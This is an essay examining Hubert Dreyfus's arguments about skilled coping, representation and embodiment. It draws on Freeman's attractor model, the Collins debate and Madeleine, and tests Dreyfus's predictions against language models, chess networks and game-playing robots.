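1. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. This strengthens connections between neurons that were active together in its olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. The better the food satisfies the rabbit, the larger the change.
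2. When the hungry rabbit next meets a similar smell, a burst of chaotic activity spreads across the whole bulb.
3. The activity settles towards a stable pattern, called an attractor. One can picture the possible states of the bulb as a landscape and the attractor as the bottom of a valley. A ball released anywhere on the valley's sides will roll to the bottom.
4. The landscape has a valley for each class of smell that has come to matter to the rabbit. Learning a new smell adds a valley and shifts all the others.
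5. Once the smell has put the bulb in a particular valley, it has no further job. The resulting pattern reflects what the smell means to the rabbit, and readies it to eat, for instance.
6. If the action goes badly, the activity jumps to another valley and the rabbit tries something else.

Freeman placed about sixty electrodes on the surface of the bulb. He could distinguish the smells a rabbit had learned by the pattern of activity across all the electrodes, and he found that the patterns for familiar smells changed when the rabbit learned a new one. He explained these recordings in terms of attractors and supported his explanation with computer simulations. He also said that every neuron in the bulb takes part in every perception of a smell, but the recordings cannot show this because each surface electrode picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Dreyfus notes that Freeman did not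 claim to know in detail how changes in connections produce an attractor.

Dreyfus extends the model from smell to movement. He supposes that a tennis player's successes and failures have shaped a similar landscape in the parts of her brain that control movement. The sight of the ball puts her brain state on the side of a valley, and she moves in whatever way takes that state further down. In the simplest version, the state *x* changes at the rate −∇*E*(*x*), where *E*(*x*) is the height of the landscape at *x* and ∇*E*(*x*) is its slope there. The formula uses only the slope at the current point, so the system can reach the bottom without representing where the bottom is. Dreyfus compares this process to a river running down a hill.

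In *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition*, Dreyfus says that he is adapting a model of learning, and he calls the tennis player's case hypothetical. He is less careful in 2002, when he says that Freeman's theory explains "precisely" how a brain state could control such behaviour. Freeman thought that the same patterns guide movement, but Dreyfus cites no recordings of a skilled movement to show this. The valley is also a simplification, because a ball rolling downhill can only settle, while Freeman thought that the bulb's activity was chaotic and never rested for long. Dreyfus came to agree that a skilled person keeps moving on to the next thing before reaching equilibrium. He also admitted that some absorbed activities, such as conversation, do not seem to be about reducing tension.

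Later research on smell partly supports Freeman. After Linda Buck and Richard Axel identified the genes for smell receptors in 1991, researchers found that nerve cells with the same receptor connect to the same few spots in the bulb. The bulb's input therefore has a fixed layout, and some responses depend on it. In 2007 Ko Kobayakawa and colleagues reported on mice that lacked part of this layout. The mice could detect a chemical from foxes and learn to avoid it, but they had no inborn fear of it.

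Freeman's emphasis on learning better fits the next stage of the smell system, the piriform cortex. Gloria Choi, Axel and colleagues used light to activate arbitrary groups of neurons there, and mice learned to treat the activation as a sign of whatever the experimenters had paired with it, either a reward or a shock. In 2021, Carl Schoonover, Andrew Fink and colleagues found that the piriform response to a given smell changes so much in about a month that the original pattern becomes almost useless for identifying the smell. This fits Freeman's view that the brain has no fixed representations of smells.

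None of these experiments tests the extension to movement. Mark Churchland, Krishna Shenoy and colleagues came closer in 2012, when they showed that activity in the motor cortex of reaching monkeys evolves much as a dynamical system would. But even before the movement starts, the activity differs depending on which reach the monkey is about to make. Someone who believes in represented goals could say that this earlier activity represents the coming reach.

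### Representation in a very weak sense

Dreyfus grants that one could call an attractor a representation "only in the very weak sense" that it incorporates past experience and leads to action on that basis. He rules out any stronger sense because the player could never become conscious of what the attractor embodies, and he infers that it cannot be an unconscious representation either. That inference holds only if a person could become conscious of every unconscious representation, which is close to the requirement he attributes to Searle.

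Webber does not accept that requirement. He distinguishes conceptual representations, which people can reason with, from nonconceptual ones, which specify a possible state of affairs but play no part in reasoning and cannot be put into words. He argues that Dreyfus has ruled out only the first kind:

- A player who cannot say how she angled her racket may have a nonconceptual representation of the movement.
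- A stroke can feel right and still go out, but her brain might represent the movement and its intended result separately. It can also feel more or less right, because a movement can come more or less close to a represented ideal.
- Schneider might have had a nonconceptual representation of grasping his nose that was no use for pointing to it.

Webber was responding to earlier versions of the argument and also complained that Dreyfus had not said what makes coping an action rather than a reflex. The two conditions in the 2002 paper address that complaint but not the main objection.

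Webber shows only that there might be such representations. He suggests that the state of the neural system could specify the right movement, and Dreyfus can reply that a hillside determines where a river goes without specifying anything. But the rabbit differs from the river because its neural landscape was shaped by what satisfied it in the past. If something merely smells like a carrot, the bulb settles into the carrot pattern and the rabbit gets ready to eat. That looks like a mistake, and a state that can be mistaken about carrots is more than a trace of past experience. It would represent the carrot, however, rather than the goal of eating it.

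The mathematics does not favour Dreyfus's view either. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed a model of memory in which a network's activity settles into the nearest low point of an energy landscape. Each low point is a stored pattern, and the network can recover the whole pattern from part of it. Dreyfus uses the same kind of landscape to argue that the brain does not need stored memories.

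Dreyfus comes closest to conceding a stronger kind of representation in a note to the 2007 essay. He says there that Freeman's model needs to be supplemented with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The rabbit's brain learns how much reward to expect and monitors whether the expectation is being met as the rabbit approaches the carrot. If the carrot turns out to be inaccessible, the expected reward drops and the brain switches to another action. Dreyfus insists that this involves no expectation of a goal state. But an expectation of reward is about the future and can be wrong, so it seems to represent how well things will turn out, if not what will happen.

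Michael Wheeler, who shares much of Dreyfus's Heideggerian outlook, thinks that some skilled action does involve representations, but action-oriented ones. These are specific to a task, describe things in relation to the agent's body, and are of little use outside their context. Cappuccio and Wheeler give the example of Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić built to find its way around an office. When Toto keeps detecting something close on its right while its compass heading stays the same, it records a "right wall". It links these records into a map of its sensory and motor history, which it can use to return to a place but not to work out how far away the place is.

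Toto's map can be wrong, for example if someone moves a partition, so it is a representation in a fairly ordinary sense. It also reveals a gap in the argument from the river. To send Toto somewhere, its controller activates the destination on the map, and a signal spreads from there through the linked landmarks. At each landmark the robot only has to follow the signal, much as the tennis player only has to follow the slope, yet the map represents the destination. So although a player feels only which way is better, something in her brain may still represent where she is going.

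Dreyfus replied to Wheeler that "all representational states are part of the problem". A system with many action-oriented representations would face the relevance problem again. Cappuccio and Wheeler answer that Toto never has to choose from a large store of facts, because its map belongs to a mechanism with only one job. That works for Toto, but it does not explain how someone with many skills moves between them. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, conceded that action-oriented representations do not solve this part of the problem. He also conceded that a more basic process is continuous reciprocal causation, a nonrepresentational process in which many parts of a system influence one another at once.

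Cappuccio and Wheeler later argued that representations do help people change contexts. Their example is King George VI, who repeated tongue twisters before his wartime broadcast to overcome his stutter. They say that nothing in his situation was drawing the speech out of him, so he had to create a better one, and that his routine represented the situation he needed. Dreyfus could reply that the routine was deliberate preparation, in which he already allows representations. The tongue twisters may also have helped by loosening the king's speech, without representing anything.

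Scientists have no agreed definition of representation that would settle the question. Favela and Machery, in *Reply to Inês Hipólito*, report that neuroscientists and psychologists seem uncertain about which brain activity counts as representation. But part of the dispute does not depend on how the word is defined. If continuous reciprocal causation occurs throughout skilled action, no separate part of the brain has the function of standing for the target. If experimenters could instead reliably redirect a player's stroke to a different place by altering one part of her brain activity, they would have good evidence that this part represents the target in more than Dreyfus's very weak sense.

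## Does a learner need a body like ours?

Dreyfus used artificial neural networks to show how someone could learn without storing rules or memories. He also argued that a network was very unlikely to learn what people learn unless it had a body like ours.

In the kind of network Dreyfus describes in 2002, a trainer pairs an input with the right output and, without writing down any rules, adjusts the connections between simple units until the network produces that output itself.

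In 1996 Dreyfus gave the example of a network that takes in a chess position and puts out a move. If its output for a new position is close to its output for a familiar one, it has treated the two positions as alike, although nobody specified which features to compare. This avoids the difficulty he found in Husserl's account, in which a resemblance has to call up the right memory. If the output doesn't correspond to any move, the position is outside the network's experience. Dreyfus admitted that it is hard to see how a network would model a beginner, who works through rules one step at a time.

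Some psychologists objected that networks merely revive the old theory that the mind works by association. Dreyfus answered that in more sophisticated networks, the inner units are already active from what came before when an input arrives. The output depends on this state as well as on the input, much as an expert's response depends on what she expected.

Dreyfus went too far when he wrote in 2002 that a neural network not only doesn't need to retrieve specific memories but cannot. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-2, compared its output with its training data, and found 604 passages that it had memorized word for word. Some included people's names and contact details.

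Networks may also rely on represented goals. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program searches through possible continuations, but they used only its network, which goes straight from a position to a move, like the network Dreyfus imagined. In puzzles where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe trained on its internal activity predicted the move the player would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. The researchers then replaced parts of that activity with activity from a slightly altered position. Replacing it at the square where the later move would land disrupted the choice of the current move unusually severely.

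So the network's choice depends partly on a state that represents a move it has not yet made. The researchers only disrupted the choice, and steering it to a move they had picked would have been stronger evidence. Still, their result shows that training on examples, without rules, can produce something much like a represented goal, though it doesn't show whether tennis players have one.

### Everything resembles everything else

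Merleau-Ponty objected to Husserl that any two things are alike in countless ways. This is a problem for networks too, because a finite set of examples fits many different groupings. Suppose a designer trains a network to recognize chairs, and it then responds the same way to a stepladder. She will say that it has failed to generalize. Dreyfus points out that one could equally well say the network was sorting by a different type all along, and that this only became apparent with the stepladder.

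In 1992 Dreyfus told the story of an army network that seemed to have learned to pick out photographs of tanks among trees, until someone noticed that it was responding to the shadows. Nobody has traced the experiment, and it may be a legend. But Robert Geirhos and colleagues documented a real case in 2019. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the surface, they matched the shape about 96% of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network, the figure was 22%.

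How do people come to generalize alike? Dreyfus first says, following Merleau-Ponty, that a perceiver does not compare what she sees with remembered cases. She sees a partly hidden chair directly as a poor view of a chair. He concedes that this does not explain where her sense of similarity comes from, and he suggests that the body limits it in three ways:

- *Brain structure.* Inborn structure restricts how people can respond to an input. For example, a person walking away does not seem to shrink, and Dreyfus thinks the perceptual system provides this stability from the start.
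- *The order in which people meet things.* How a network generalizes depends on which inputs it gets first and how often. In a laboratory the trainer controls this, but for a creature that moves around, it depends on the creature's body. Things within reach turn up early and often, so the kind of grip they offer becomes an obvious way for them to be alike.
- *What counts as satisfaction.* Researchers decide what to reward a network for, whereas an animal learns from what satisfies it. Situations count as alike if the same response brings satisfaction in both. In 1996 Dreyfus identified this satisfaction with progress towards maximal grip, which depends on the structure of the body.

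Dreyfus also drew on the philosopher Samuel Todes, who had worked out in detail how the human body gives the perceived world its layout. People face what they are dealing with and move forward more easily than backward, so the world divides into what lies ahead and what they have left behind. They must also balance against gravity, which gives them an up and a down they did not choose.

In 2002 Dreyfus wrote that nothing is more alien to us than a network with no up or down, front or back, or inside or outside, no preferred way of moving, and no emotional response to success or failure. He thought the odds were "overwhelming" against such a network seeing the similarities we see, distinguishing what we find relevant, or noticing what is obvious to us. Disembodied creatures, he wrote, would look "hopelessly stupid" to us. In 2007 he went further and demanded a model of our needs and culture.

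The 2002 claim was a prediction rather than a proof. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, likewise denies that Dreyfus was criticizing every possible form of AI. In 1996 Dreyfus made an exception for chess. He said a disembodied being could master it on an imagined board, because it would need only a way to take in a situation and act to change it. Leela's skill at chess is therefore not evidence against him.

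The argument has a gap, though. Dreyfus says that the three constraints "may be all that is needed" to explain why people generalize alike, which would make them sufficient. To conclude that a network without a body will almost certainly fail, he also needs to show that nothing else could make it generalize as people do. He does not consider in either paper whether language could.

### Madeleine

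The sociologist Harry Collins thought that people could learn through language much of what Dreyfus believed required a body, and the two argued about this from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died. A central case in their debate was Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy and had never used her hands, but she spoke fluently and had learned a great deal from books others had read to her. The AI researcher Doug Lenat had already used her case against Dreyfus. He argued that if she could become fluent through conversation, a computer without a human body could too.

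In *The New Orthodoxy*, Collins accepts that the bodies of a species shape its language. People talk about chairs as they do because most of them can sit down. But he thinks an individual can learn to talk about chairs without being able to sit, as long as she has enough of a body to take part in conversation.

He tested this with imitation games, in which a judge questions two people and tries to tell which has first-hand experience. Colour-blind people passed as people who see colours, having heard others talk about colours all their lives. Collins had spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their work. When nine of them compared his answers to technical questions with a real physicist's, seven could not tell which was which and two picked Collins as the physicist.

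Dreyfus replied that Madeleine does have a body. She has feelings, and her body has an inside and an outside and moves through the world, even if other people have to move it. Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, credits a more developed version of this reply to Evan Selinger and suspects that Todes influenced Dreyfus's thinking. In this version, a learner needs a "generalized body", with senses, a front and a back, and a feeling for the pull of gravity. Madeleine has one, unlike an ordinary computer.

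Sacks's own account supports the reply. He found that Madeleine's hands had normal sensation, and he asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach. One day she reached out and took a bagel. Within a year, at about sixty, she was modelling heads in clay. Her case is therefore poor evidence about what a learner with no body could do, and so are the cases of colour-blind people and visiting sociologists. In a 2007 exchange with Dreyfus and Collins, Selinger challenged Collins to explain how a disembodied entity could become fluent in any language, and Collins conceded that he had shown less than he had thought.

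Collins later changed his position further. Cats and dogs have generalized bodies and grow up surrounded by human talk, yet they never learn to speak. He concluded that a learner needs the right kind of brain, and that human brains evolved together with human bodies and human speech. Madeleine inherited such a brain. Collins still thought that if engineers could build an equivalent for a computer, the computer might learn from talk alone.

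### What language models have learned

Large language models come close to the test Selinger asked for. They are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, and many early ones learned from nothing else. Current models converse fluently on almost any subject, explain jokes and write complex software. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, people chose it as the person 73% of the time.

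Dreyfus's prediction was wrong, at least about networks that learn from text. Collins was also wrong about machines. In 2008 he thought a machine would have to live in a society, as people do, to pass a well-designed test of this kind. He proposed asking it to edit passages that require an understanding of the argument, such as one in which the misspelling "weerd" is deliberate. Current models do this easily, though they have learned about societies only from written records. This suggests that Collins was right that much can be learned through language, and even underestimated how much.

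A model might talk like a person and still group things differently. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues tested this by giving models three objects at a time from a set of 1,854 and asking which was least like the other two. One model worked from words alone, while another also used pictures. From 4.7 million of these judgements, the researchers derived 66 dimensions that could predict the models' choices. Most of the dimensions were easy to interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in people's judgements. The dimensions also matched activity in areas of the human brain that respond to bodies, places and faces. These results go against Dreyfus's view that a disembodied network would fail to pick out the same similarities as people.

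In another study, Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from thousands of people. The models came closest to people on qualities that don't depend directly on the senses or movement, such as how pleasant a word is. They did less well on the senses, and worst on how strongly people associate a word with actions of the hand, foot or other parts of the body. Dreyfus would have expected a difference there. Models that were also trained on images came closer to people on vision.

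This pattern fits the idea that people learn some similarities by moving and handling things. But the improvement from images suggests that a model can gain some of what it lacks from more data, without a body. Work on vision suggests the same. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that a network much larger than ResNet-50, also without a body, relied on shape rather than surface 87% of the time, close to the human figure.

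### Table tennis

The dispute over physical skill began with ping-pong. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Seymour Papert (1968), an AI researcher at MIT and a hostile critic, reports that Dreyfus had doubted whether a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play. Papert answered that this was a routine engineering question, on which Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty could have no bearing.

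Engineers have since shown that a robot can learn to play table tennis without a body like ours. In 2024 a team at Google DeepMind described a robot arm that played 29 people and won 13 of the matches. It beat all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to every advanced player. In 2026 Sony AI described a stronger robot, Ace, which learned to control its strokes by trial and error in simulation. It won three of five matches against elite players under official rules, and lost both of its matches against professionals. Ace is an arm without legs, and it sees the ball through cameras placed around the court.

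Driving, Dreyfus's usual example of bodily skill, is also something machines can now do. Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely heavily on trained networks, carry passengers through ordinary city traffic. Researchers at the company compared crashes over 56.7 million miles of this driving with estimates for human drivers in the same areas, and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

These machines count against Dreyfus's claim in 1996 that networks could not acquire our skills until engineers put them into robots "with a body structure like ours". They do not show that a physical skill can exist without a body. A car has a front and a back and moves forward more easily than backward, so it has part of what Todes described. The machines also do not meet Dreyfus's third constraint. Ace's designers decided what to reward during training, and Ace gets no satisfaction from a good return.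 It still plays well, so a learner can acquire at least this skill from a measure of success that someone else chose.

### Relevance without concern

The best defence of Dreyfus starts from where language models get their data. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that the models avoid the problem of how symbols acquire meaning rather than solve it, because they reuse the connections between words and the world that people have made by perceiving and acting. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, similarly attribute the models' fluency to the traces that human involvement in the world has left in language.

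If this is right, Dreyfus's three constraints acted on the people who wrote the text, who had already sorted the world into chairs, tools and insults before any model trained on their words. This would also help explain the findings of Xu and colleagues, since people rarely write down what their feet are doing. It is a good explanation of why Dreyfus's prediction failed, but the prediction was still wrong, because he had said that the network itself would need a body to generalize as we do.

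Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, takes a different approach, and grants that current networks can find what is relevant. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. For each word it processes, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, and compares it with another list, called a key, for each word it can draw on. The comparison gives word *j* a score *s*ⱼ. The network then turns the scores into weights:

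*w*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₖ)

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, and a word with a larger weight contributes more to the result. Training has already shaped the queries and keys, so the regress that Dreyfus found in Minsky's frames does not arise.

Shakeri objects that the network calculates relevance but does not care about anything. In Heidegger's account, people's choices matter to them partly because they know they will die. A network has no death to face and nothing at stake. Shakeri thinks this helps explain why a program that recommends whatever gets the most clicks cannot ask whether it should.

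That example is weak because such a program cannot consider whether a goal is worth pursuing. A language model can discuss that question, and it will refuse some requests. Shakeri could answer that it learned to do so from people who did care. If so, a machine that doesn't care can still do much of what caring leads people to do, and its lack of care explains less about its behaviour than Shakeri suggests.

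Shakeri asks what a machine is doing when it performs a task, accepting that whether it can perform the task is no longer the question. This is reasonable, but Dreyfus was addressing the earlier question in 2002, when he predicted that disembodied networks would fail to cope in ways we find intelligent. Papert had complained of the same shift in 1968, when discussions of whether a machine could play chess kept turning into discussions of whether its inner experience would be like ours. He credited Dreyfus with mainly addressing the first question.
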